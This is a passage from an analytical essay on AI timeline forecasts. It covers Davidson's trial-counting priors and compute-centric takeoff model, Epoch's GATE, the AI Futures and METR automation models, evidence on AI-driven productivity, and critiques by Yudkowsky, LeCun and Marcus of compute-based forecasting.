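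GPT-3 used 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so by 2020 developers had failed at about 2.5 orders of magnitude. In his cautious scenario, compute becomes 100 times cheaper by 2036 and the largest budget rises from GPT-3's $4.6 million to $100 million. Together these add 3.3 orders of magnitude. With v equal to 1, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

1 − (20 + 2.5) ÷ (20 + 2.5 + 3.3) = 13 percent.

Without counting past failures to build transformative AI, the same 3.3 orders of magnitude would have given 14 percent, so the whole history of AI lowers the forecast by about one percentage point. Most of that history doesn't enter the calculation, because the largest training runs were still far below 10^21 FLOP when AlexNet appeared in 2012.

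The result depends on where the counting starts. Davidson also tried a version that starts from the compute a dollar could buy in 1956 and gives an even chance of success by 10^24 FLOP, the compute of a human childhood. In this version, developers had already failed across nearly 18 orders of magnitude of compute, which lowered the chance of success by 2036 from about 15 percent to 9 percent. The early failures matter here because the version assumes that 1950s computers had a real chance of success. Anyone who accepts that those computers were much too slow has little reason to count their failures.

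Compute has grown much faster than in the cautious scenario, in which the largest training run reaches about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2036. Developers had nearly reached that level by 2025. By the calculation above, they had an 87 percent chance of getting there without building AGI, so the absence of AGI is not surprising. If the current growth rate continues, the largest run will reach 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, and the same formula gives about a 9 percent chance of AGI along the way.

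Davidson's overall estimate combines the three kinds of trial and reserves some probability for AGI being impossible. It gives an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 (with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent) and a 20 percent chance by 2100. He also calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, the chance by 2036 would drop to 4.6 percent, largely because eleven years would remain instead of sixteen.

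### Objections to counting trials

One objection is that the same method would give a respectable probability to any far-fetched goal, such as finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson answered that the inputs would differ. Alchemists tried for many centuries, few people are trying now, and most experts think the goal impossible, whereas most regard AGI as possible in principle. This is a fair reply, but it shows how heavily the result depends on the inputs. Davidson chose them by judgement, and his range from 1 to 18 percent comes from varying them within limits he found reasonable.

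A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* thought the method gave dates that were too late, because the number of people interested in AI timelines grows as AGI approaches, so anyone in that group should expect to live near the end of the wait. If the group grows exponentially, half of its members live within the last doubling. Researchers in 1970 could have made the same argument and would have been wrong. A defender could reply that most people who ever use the argument will be right. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether they are in that majority.

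Another reader, responding to *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, rejected the idea of a "first trial" because nobody can say where one attempt at AGI ends and the next begins. The reader also saw no sensible way to assign the first attempt a probability that would affect the estimates for all the others. Research builds up in stages, and AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1990. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These models gave much lower chances of AGI in the early decades, but after about 50 years their estimates were within a factor of two of his simple model's, provided the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain.

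A forecast based only on the absence of AGI so far is weak because it ignores what people know about the abilities still missing. To show how much this can matter, Davidson supposed that AGI needs several unrelated abilities and applied Laplace's rule to each. With one ability still missing in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20 percent. With two missing it is 4 percent, and with three it is 0.8 percent, though even then it reaches 22 percent by 2120. He thought it unrealistic to treat the abilities as unrelated, because that would mean mastering 997 out of 1,000 abilities made the last three no easier.

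## Models in which AI automates work by degrees

Bio Anchors has a single threshold, so weaker systems do not affect its forecast date, although Cotra expected them to be useful. Systems that do a fifth or half of human work could generate revenue for larger training runs and help to design better chips and algorithms. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) added these effects to Cotra's approach. Its median date for AI that can do all cognitive work was 2043, ten years earlier than the Bio Anchors median.

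### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson rates AI by the share of cognitive tasks it could readily automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is anything the brain does or a person could do remotely, so even a plumber's job includes some. "Readily" means that employers would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Because the scale measures what AI could do, actual use may lag behind it.

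AI that could automate 20 percent of these tasks would add about $10 trillion a year to world output, because output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of that pays for labour. Davidson admits that 20 percent is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5 percent, and by 50 percent AI might already have transformed the world. At 100 percent, AI does every cognitive task as well as a human professional, which is what he means by AGI.

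The effective FLOP gap is the extra effective compute needed to train AI that can do 100 percent of cognitive tasks, compared with AI that can do 20 percent. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. He estimates that, with 2020 methods, training would take 10^32 FLOP for the 20 percent stage and 10^36 for the 100 percent stage. He calls the time between the two stages the "takeoff".

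He used the size of the AI market to estimate how much cognitive work AI could automate in 2023. Analysts put the market at between $10 billion and $100 billion. Automating 1 percent of cognitive work would be worth about $500 billion a year, so AI could automate less than 1 percent.

### How partial automation feeds back

Partial automation can speed up all three of the trends that make larger training runs affordable.

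Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks in chip research. The researchers can put all their time into the other half, so they get at least twice as much done. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, the minimum gain is

1 ÷ (1 − x).

Companies can also run far more copies of the AI than there were researchers, which raises output further until the remaining human tasks prevent more gains. With Davidson's best guess about how tightly tasks depend on one another, the maximum gain is the cube of the minimum. Automating half of the tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64.

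Davidson applies the same arithmetic to research on algorithms and to the economy as a whole. Faster research makes compute cheaper and algorithms more efficient, while a larger economy leaves more money for training. The next training run uses more effective compute, the resulting AI automates more tasks, and the cycle repeats. He also expects investors to "wake up" at some point to what AI is worth and then raise their spending much faster.

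| Input | Davidson's central value |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can automate when investors wake up | 6% |
| World spending on compute after that | doubles every 3 years |
| Share of the world's AI chips used in the largest run | triples every year, up to a cap |
| Annual spending on hardware research | grows 17% a year |
| Effect of doubling all past spending on hardware research | compute per dollar doubles 5 times |
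| Effect of doubling all past spending on software research | algorithmic efficiency doubles 1.25 times |

Some tasks need equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson guesses that even an unlimited supply of AGIs could make hardware research only about 100 times faster, and world output only about six times larger, until more machines were built. The compute available for experiments limits software research in the same way.

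Davidson first worked out how long people would take to cross the gap without help from AI. Effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders of magnitude take eight years. His full simulation includes more delays and gives 12 years. When he lets AI automate research and other work along the way, the time drops to five years. He then ran the simulation 10,000 times with inputs drawn from his ranges, and the median time was three years. Crossing the gap took under ten months in a tenth of the runs and over 12 years in another tenth.

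The wide spread comes partly from how much developers can still increase spending. If AGI needs relatively little compute, the largest run will still use a small fraction of the world's chips when AI reaches the 20 percent stage. A developer could then cross much of the gap within a year or two just by buying or renting a larger share of them.

### Why a wide gap can bring AGI sooner

A simplified version of Davidson's model, with invented starting conditions, shows how the size of the gap affects the date. In it, developers start ten orders of magnitude short of the compute for AGI, and human effort alone raises effective compute by half an order of magnitude a year. The model leaves out any help from AI before the 20 percent stage. After that, progress speeds up by the minimum gain, 1 ÷ (1 − x), and each order of magnitude of compute automates an equal share of the remaining tasks.

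The time needed for each step is then proportional to the share of tasks still left to people. This share falls evenly from 80 percent to zero, so it averages 40 percent, and crossing the gap takes 40 percent as long as it would without AI. For a gap of G orders of magnitude, the crossing takes

0.4 × G ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 × G years.

| Gap | Years until the 20% stage | Years from 20% to 100% | Years until AGI |
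|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | 16 | 1.6 | 17.6 |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 12 | 3.2 | 15.2 |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 8 | 4.8 | 12.8 |

Without automation, AGI would take 20 years in every case. A wide gap makes the transition slower but brings AGI sooner, because useful AI appears earlier and has longer to speed up the rest of the work. With a narrow gap, people do most of the work without AI's help, and then AI goes from modest usefulness to doing everything in under two years.

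Davidson found the same pattern in his full model. With a requirement of 10^36 FLOP and a gap of four orders of magnitude, AGI arrives in 2044, six years earlier than in Bio Anchors with the same requirement. With 10^39 FLOP and a gap of six orders of magnitude, it arrives in 2050, 12 years earlier than in Bio Anchors. He concluded that the requirement would probably have to be very high and the gap narrow for AGI to arrive after 2060.

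Davidson's assumptions about growth have since proved too low. At the measured rate of about one order of magnitude a year, developers would cross a four-order gap in four years without any help from AI. Starting from the largest run of 2025, worth roughly 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms if algorithmic progress is fast, they would reach 10^32 FLOP around 2028 and 10^36 around 2032. Crox got a similar date, 2030, by correcting Davidson's inputs, so faster growth probably explains most of the change in the forecast. The 2030 and 2032 dates both assume that the growth continues and that 10^36 FLOP is roughly the right requirement.

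### The evidence for the size of the gap

Davidson couldn't measure the gap directly, since no AI had reached even the 20 percent stage, so he first looked for limits on its size. If AGI needs 10^36 FLOP and a model trained with 10^27 FLOP couldn't automate 20 percent of tasks, the gap must be under nine orders of magnitude. In 2023 he thought a 10^27 FLOP model, with about 300 times the effective compute of the best system then available, would fall short of 20 percent.

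Davidson also used the history of language models to estimate the gap, and got a smaller number. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and anyone could compare the two. He guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20 percent to 100 percent of tasks, which makes the gap about five orders of magnitude of training compute. He also noted that models seemed likely to master some language tests with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others, and jobs differ from one another more than language tests do.

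Comparisons of brain size suggested a much narrower gap. Among people, a brain that is 10 percent larger is associated with about five extra IQ points. It takes about 24 such increases to make a brain ten times larger, so Davidson extrapolated "heroically" to a gain of 120 points, which seemed enough to separate a worker who can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks from one who can do them all. Training a model that is ten times larger takes about 100 times the compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. It would be one order of magnitude if training compute only has to grow in proportion to model size, as the computation in a human childhood grows with brain size. Comparing chimpanzees with people gives similar numbers.

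The comparison with brains is the weakest of these arguments. No human brain is anywhere near ten times the size of another, so the extrapolation goes far beyond the data. It also assumes that AI improves evenly across tasks. Davidson pointed out that AI may be far better than people at some tasks and very bad at others, in which case quite limited systems could automate a lot of work. The models of 2026 fit that description, since they write working programs but can't do many jobs that people find easy. This unevenness favours a wider gap than the brain data suggest.

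Training horizons could also widen the gap. If models can learn 20 percent of tasks from feedback every ten seconds but need monthly feedback to learn the rest, learning the rest takes over five orders of magnitude more training compute. This argument is now somewhat weaker, because developers have extended models to tasks of many hours without using nearly as much compute as full long-horizon training would require.

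One argument for a narrow gap is that it is often hard to hand over part of a job without reorganising the rest, so an AI may have to be nearly good enough to do the whole job before an employer can readily use it for any part. Davidson chose four orders of magnitude as a compromise among these arguments. In his simulations, he also discarded any combination of inputs which implied that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research and development, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

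### GATE: an economy that chooses how much to invest

Davidson set the growth of investment by hand. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead describes an economic model in which investment depends on what AI can earn. An imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, computer chips and research to maximize consumers' total benefit over time. The planner invests heavily in AI only if automation will soon pay for itself.

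In GATE, training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and runtime compute determines how many "digital workers" can do them. The planner can also run a smaller model for longer to complete tasks that are somewhat beyond it, but each digital worker then needs more compute. Davidson considered this trade-off important. He estimated that by the time somebody trained an AGI, the world would have enough compute to run about ten trillion copies of it, so developers might get the same work several years earlier by giving a less capable model more runtime compute.

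In GATE, the automated share of work stays at its starting value until training compute reaches the lower edge of the gap. It then rises by an equal amount for every tenfold increase in compute, until AI can do everything. Suppose AI starts at 2 percent of tasks, full automation needs 10^36 FLOP, and the gap is four orders of magnitude. AI then does 2 percent of tasks at 10^32 FLOP, 51 percent at 10^34 and 100 percent at 10^36. It reaches 20 percent, where Davidson's gap begins, at about 10^32.7 FLOP, so a gap of four orders of magnitude in GATE is about 3.3 on Davidson's definition.

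Epoch AI sets the starting share of automated tasks at the level that would make the planner spend the same fraction of world output on compute as the world actually spends. This assumes that current spending is justified by what AI can do today, so the method will overestimate AI's current abilities if investors are paying for abilities they expect it to have in a few years.

Epoch AI built GATE for exploring scenarios, so it has no single forecast date. The date depends on the compute requirement and the gap that the user enters, and on other settings, such as how much more efficient algorithms can become than in 2025. That limit is 10,000 times by default, but the user can choose any value from 50 times to 100 million times. In the model, people who lose their tasks to AI move immediately to tasks that AI can't yet do, which makes growth faster than it would be with retraining and unemployment.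 GATE also leaves out the supply of data and the effect of AI on research outside computing.

In an optional version of the model, the planner is unsure which of several curves connects compute to automation. The curves are identical at first, but some level off before AI can do everything. Investors who see only the early part can't tell which curve they are on, and may invest more cautiously. Epoch AI assumes in its simulations that the true curve reaches 100 percent. The data up to 2026 are equally compatible with one that levels off earlier, which is a difficulty for every forecast in this section.

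### The AI Futures model: from coding to everything else

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on AI research. It forecasts when AI will fully automate coding, a stage the group calls the Automated Coder, and when AI will far surpass the best people at almost every cognitive task.

In this model, more effective compute lengthens METR's time horizon, a measure of present AI ability, and coding is fully automated once the horizon is long enough. AI also develops research taste, meaning good judgement about which experiments to run, and both abilities make algorithms improve faster. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new improvements, progress keeps accelerating until it approaches physical limits. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose inputs that gave this outcome a 38 percent chance. His median time from the Automated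 Coder to superintelligence was two years, and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half.

The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model the group had published with its scenario *AI 2027*. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. In August 2026 the group moved its forecast slightly earlier.

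The result depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. The group assumes that it does, reasoning that a system able to work reliably for a month may need little more to work for a year. If every doubling takes the same amount, the model forecasts the Automated Coder for 2042. A few years of time-horizon measurements aren't enough to show which assumption is right, since a steady trend and a slightly accelerating one look much alike over that period.

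METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reaches a similar forecast with a much simpler model, which relates effective compute directly to the share of AI research that AI can do, without using time horizons. The median date depends most on how quickly improvements in algorithms become harder to find and how quickly automation rises with compute. At current rates of growth, AI research output in the model increases 300 to 3,000 times by 2035, even if people still do a small part of the work. Algorithms become between a thousand and a hundred million times more efficient over the same period, a range too wide to predict with much precision how capable AI would be by then.

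### More code, but not much more software

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. This suggests that partial automation has not yet had large effects on the economy. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. The survey doesn't directly contradict Davidson's scale, which counts work that AI could take over within a year if employers tried. But his model assumes that AI does a task as soon as it is able to, so it probably overestimates how soon a growing economy will pay for larger training runs. Investors can make up the shortfall, and most of the AI companies' spending has come from them rather than from sales.

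Programming should show the effects of automation earlier than most other work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched their output to records of their AI use. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of changes developers submitted by 40 percent. The increase was 140 percent when developers added agents that they direct step by step, and 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

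Much less of this reached users. MIT Sloan's summary of the study reports that software releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps in four large app stores, but no rise in total use. They attribute this to the human steps between writing code and releasing a product, which have not sped up to match.

Their estimate of how strongly these steps hold back the rest matters for Davidson's model. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when extra work by AI can't make up for a shortage of human work at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, while Davidson's best guess is equivalent to about 0.67. Using 0.25 in his formula lowers the maximum gain from automating half of the tasks from 8-fold to 2.5-fold, and the maximum from automating three-quarters from 64-fold to about 6-fold. The minimum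 gains stay the same. The comparison is rough, because a company training AI models may have different bottlenecks from a company selling apps, and both may find ways around them with time. Still, it suggests that enormous numbers of AI workers will help less than Davidson expected while people remain essential to the process.

AI companies report much larger effects on their own work. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the company said its engineers were merging eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Technical workers in a broader METR survey estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Under Davidson's minimum formula, a fourfold gain would mean that AI had automated three-quarters of the work, while a 30 percent gain in finished products would mean it had automated less than a quarter.

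The self-reports are probably too high. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and writing code is an early step in research, as in software development. Anthropic also judged decisions about AI research made by people and by Claude. The Claude models of 2025 did better than the people half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Although Anthropic was testing its own models, this evidence is more direct because choosing what to do next is closer than writing code to the taste that is decisive in the AI Futures model.

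### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They call such an acceleration self-sustaining. Automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding new improvements might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

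They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A threefold increase in training compute is associated with a gain of about seven points, and they assumed that a threefold improvement in algorithms has the same effect. In recent years, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each grown about threefold a year. To replace growth in researchers and chips, AI would therefore have to triple research effort with every seven-point gain, or raise it by about 15 percent per point.

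To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Earlier studies had found no clear benefit from AI at the start of this period, and one found that it slowed programmers down. If researchers have become four times as productive since then, the gain is 9 percent per point. Seven points would then multiply research effort by only about 1.8, so the feedback would fade without more people and compute.

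The 15 percent threshold assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, but one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which covers every stage of developing a model, is tenfold. If research effort still grew only threefold, each improvement was easier to find than they assumed, and the threshold drops to about 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent would be enough. On the other hand, METR's survey suggests that the fourfold gain is an overestimate, and a twofold gain amounts to only about 4 percent per point, which is below both thresholds. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had increased 100-fold in six months.

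The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point has probably been rising, so Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 percent.

Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still make transformative AI arrive sooner. In Davidson's simulations, spending and research staff keep growing while AI helps, so progress doesn't depend on AI feedback alone. The forecasts of two years or less from automated coding to superintelligence depend much more on strong feedback, because two years is too short to build many more chip factories or train many more researchers.

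Acceleration could also be confined to a few kinds of work. AI is best at improving things that a computer can test quickly, such as the speed of a program. If a training method had two stages that each used half of the compute, and AI could improve only one of them, then even cutting that stage's compute to zero would only halve the total. Progress would stall until somebody improved the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think AI could become much better at optimising algorithms and at mathematics while it improves slowly at messier work. Davidson's model allows AI research to be somewhat easier to automate than other work, but it puts every task on one scale, so enough compute for the hardest research is nearly enough for everything else.

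## Whether compute is the limiting factor

All of these models assume that once developers can afford enough compute, they will find the methods, data and training environments they need. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks new ideas could make the compute requirement far smaller than any comparison with brains suggests. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus argue that today's methods will fall short however much compute developers use.

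### Yudkowsky's case against biological estimates

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues that the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute an AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can chart only the first of these, and being wrong about either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast.

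Yudkowsky compares Cotra's reasoning to a forecast based on electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy very differently. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing them by computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how a brain uses it or how a future AGI would. For example, a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps one after another in a second, so it may need far less computation for some tasks.

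Yudkowsky also expects estimates of this type to be too high. Around 2006, somebody online calculated that evolution had used about 10^43 operations to produce the human brain, and concluded that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky says he dismissed the number at once. He didn't know that gradient descent would become the standard way to train AI, but he was confident that researchers would find a method that needed less compute than rerunning evolution. He thinks they will also find one that needs less compute than training a brain-sized network by gradient descent, particularly if they have until 2050.

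The essay also cites "Platt's law", named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years away. Cotra's median in 2020 was about 2050. Yudkowsky also counts Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* as a failed prediction of strong AI by 2010. Readers disputed this because the passage they found is a forecast about hardware, that 10 trillion operations per second would be available in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 computer by 2030. Platt's law isn't very exact either. According to *Biological Anchors*, Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts and agreed that it didn't match the law well. When he dropped all dates after 2100, the fit improved, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

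The historical argument is the weaker part of the essay. Even if every forecast had put transformative AI thirty years away, that would show only that forecasters tend to choose that number, not that the true date is earlier or later.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky answered that Cotra calculated when one very expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable, without assuming that developers would take it. If somebody finds a cheaper route first, transformative AI arrives earlier, so the calculation still gives some indication of how late that is likely to be.

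He also said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power and showed insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and if no better measure were available. He thought compute came much closer to meeting these conditions.

His answer also addresses a parody in *Biological Anchors*, in which a Victorian scientist tries to predict when people will build ships that travel through space. The scientist notes that the Moon travels through space and takes it to be about 350 kilometres across, a tenth of its real size. The largest ship of 1858 is about 200 metres long and ships double in length every 18 years, so the scientist predicts a ship the size of the Moon in 2052. The mistake is to track size when space travel requires a rocket. Unlike longer ships, which never got any closer to space, AI systems did become more capable as they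 used more compute.

Karnofsky turned the idea of a bound into ranges of probability that he thought a reasonable person could defend.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

He accepted that compute is the only major obstacle in Cotra's model but probably not in reality. Developers must also find a way to give a model a huge number of attempts at the tasks that matter, which could be prohibitively difficult. His confidence about 2060 rests partly on researchers having forty years and strong financial incentives to solve such problems.

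The argument supports the lower ends of these ranges better than the upper ends. If an extravagant training run will be affordable by 2060, that is a reason not to give transformative AI by that year a very low probability. But a cheaper route could be found at any time, so the argument doesn't justify keeping the probability for 2036 below 50 percent. Karnofsky set that limit because he saw no particular sign of a new approach and thought 15 years might be too short to assemble the right training data. Many forecasters now consider that judgement too cautious.

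### Would the expensive route work?

The bound also fails if the compute-heavy approach doesn't work at all. Yudkowsky suspected that a model with exactly GPT's design, scaled up to brain size, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He guessed it would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". Karnofsky didn't expect the exact GPT design to work either, but he thought something not too different probably would, given decades to develop new training environments and methods.

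This disagreement matters more than the one about watts, and so far Karnofsky's side has held up better. METR estimated GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more. But developers have since added reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's guess about the unmodified design.

His general expectation held up better than his specific guesses. He chose the mixture of experts as an example of the kind of improvement that could upset Cotra's calculation, though he doubted it would lead anywhere. Developers now use it in large models such as Mistral Large 4. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds no new paradigm of the kind he had in mind, but credits his reasoning that AGI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because another approach replaced it.

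Yudkowsky's two criticisms are in tension. If scaling might never work, Cotra's date could be too early as easily as too late. His imaginary opponents make this point in the essay, and he admits that it has some force. He answers that biology provides very little evidence about the date, and that he has other reasons for thinking Cotra's date is too late. The claim about biology seems too strong. The brain estimate was a poor guide to the size of model that can do skilled work, but it gave a reason to take AI in this century seriously when many people saw none.

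### LeCun and Marcus: the wrong kind of system

Yann LeCun helped invent the neural networks that recognise images, and left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that develops an alternative to language models. He thinks hardware matters, and in *Deep Learning Hardware*, a talk to chip designers, LeCun (2019) called the history of neural networks "inextricable from hardware". But he argues that a system trained mainly to predict text won't learn how the physical world works, or how to plan actions in it. He wants a "world model" that learns, largely from video, to predict the consequences of actions without predicting every detail.

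In talks in 2025, LeCun supported this by comparing a language model's training text with what a four-year-old has seen. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he assumed that each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries about one byte per second:

2 million bytes per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 10^14 bytes.

A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 10^14 bytes at three bytes per token. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that much text. LeCun concludes that text alone can't lead to human-level intelligence, because even a small child has taken in as much data through sight.

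But the number of bytes doesn't measure how much a learner can get from the data. Most of what a child sees in one second is almost identical to what they saw the second before, and children born blind still learn to reason and plan. Even if LeCun is right about the kind of data and training a model needs, a system that learns from video also needs a lot of compute, so developers might still have to wait until they could afford it.

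He has also argued that errors build up as a model writes. As in tasks with many steps, even a small chance of error at each word makes a very long answer almost certain to fail. This would seriously limit models that couldn't recover from errors, but models that reason at length can notice a mistake and go back, and METR attributes part of the growth in time horizons to better recovery.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised neural networks since long before language models became popular. He argues that they do well on problems similar to their training data but remain unreliable on unfamiliar ones. He thinks a reliable system also needs explicit rules and symbols, like those in ordinary computer programs.

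In 2025 Marcus drew attention to *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Apple researchers tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs one at a time. The models solved small versions but failed completely on larger ones, even when the prompt contained the procedure for solving them. Critics replied that the test required models to write out every move, and a stack of ten discs takes at least 1,023 moves. Many of the same models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs.

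That reply helps Marcus in one way, because a network that writes and runs a program combines a neural network with explicit rules, and Marcus has claimed such systems as support for his view. But developers built these systems by training language models to use ordinary software, not by replacing the models. The claim that no amount of compute will make current methods sufficient is much harder to defend if "current methods" includes models with such tools. If it excludes them, the claim could be true without transformative AI being delayed.

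The benchmark evidence counts against the strongest version of the objection. If Marcus is right, unfamiliar puzzles should be especially hard for language models, yet GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the neutral software. The weaker version is still consistent with the evidence, since METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and models are still clumsy when they control robots. But current models' failures don't show whether more training would fix the problem, and neither LeCun nor Marcus has identified a level of compute at which improvement should stop.

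### Old methods on new machines, and the reverse

One way to separate the effects of compute and ideas is to combine the hardware of one period with the software of another. This is easy in chess because old programs still run. *Biological Anchors* reports a comparison by Paul Christiano between Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, and Stockfish 8, a much later program. A team could have won in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on compute if it had had modern software, or more than 1,000 times less if it had had modern hardware.

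By this measure, hardware mattered more. But Christiano points out that ideas mattered more for reaching the 2015 level of play. The old programs stop gaining much from extra compute well before that level, so hardware alone can't get them there. How much credit ideas deserve therefore depends on the level of performance being considered.

Mark Xu, another participant in the debate over Yudkowsky's essay, proposed that each method has a range in which extra compute helps, beyond which the gains shrink quickly. Within an old method's range, a new one may be only slightly better. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving after the old one has stopped. Vanessa Kosoy had asked whether the scripted chatbots of the 1960s could match GPT-3 if somebody scaled them up. Xu's explanation implies that they couldn't, because they weren't limited by compute.

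Researchers competing for the Netflix Prize had compute but no good way to use it. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of how customers would rate films. Yudkowsky notes that the leading entry of 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models. A researcher today would probably train one larger network instead, but at the time, wider networks helped little and nobody could train much deeper ones properly.

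Andrej Karpathy tested the opposite case, modern methods on an old problem, by rebuilding a 1989 neural network that LeCun and others had designed to read handwritten postcodes. *深度神经网络*, a Chinese digest of his essay, reports that modern training techniques reduced the error rate by 60 percent. Karpathy also found that the basic approach had changed little in 33 years, while datasets and models had grown about 100 million times larger. Three decades of better methods produced a useful but limited improvement in a network that already read postcodes fairly well.

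### Improvements that need scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain. They trained small language models, of up to 29 million parameters, with and without the main improvements of that period. At the smallest scale, all the improvements they tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

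Most of the missing gain seems to come from a change in design. Before 2017, leading language models were often LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The transformer, the design behind GPT, processes all the words in a text at once during training. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs do, so their advantage grows with scale. At 2017 levels of compute, an LSTM needs about 77 times as much compute to match a transformer. If the trend continues to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount for notable models in 2023, the factor would be 352.

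The other improvement that grew with scale was the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data, which gave a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, these two improvements account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

This result supports one of Yudkowsky's tests of Cotra's model. He calculated that if her rate of algorithmic progress had applied in the past, a pre-transformer design could have matched GPT-2 with about twice the compute. By the new estimate, it would have needed more than 77 times as much, since GPT-2's training run was larger than typical runs of 2017. A developer with enough money might still have matched GPT-2 with the older design.

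The numbers are uncertain because they are extrapolated from very small models. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the 352-fold figure considerably. Researchers have also spent years tuning transformers but far less time on large LSTMs. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used a different method, based on published translation results, and estimated the transformer's advantage at 20 to 50 times. That is close enough to the 77-fold estimate to suggest that the advantage is real.

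Sanderson and colleagues class mixture of experts as an improvement that needs scale and estimate a sevenfold gain from it, while Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain. In small experiments, Sanderson and colleagues found that the improvements they had classed as needing scale made the smallest models worse and had roughly no net effect on larger ones. The trend is in the expected direction, but the experiments never reached a scale where these improvements clearly helped.

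If this account is right, forecasters can't treat compute and algorithmic progress as separate trends. Some apparent algorithmic progress comes from using the same algorithm with more compute, so a halt in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress. The measured rate also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. In a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

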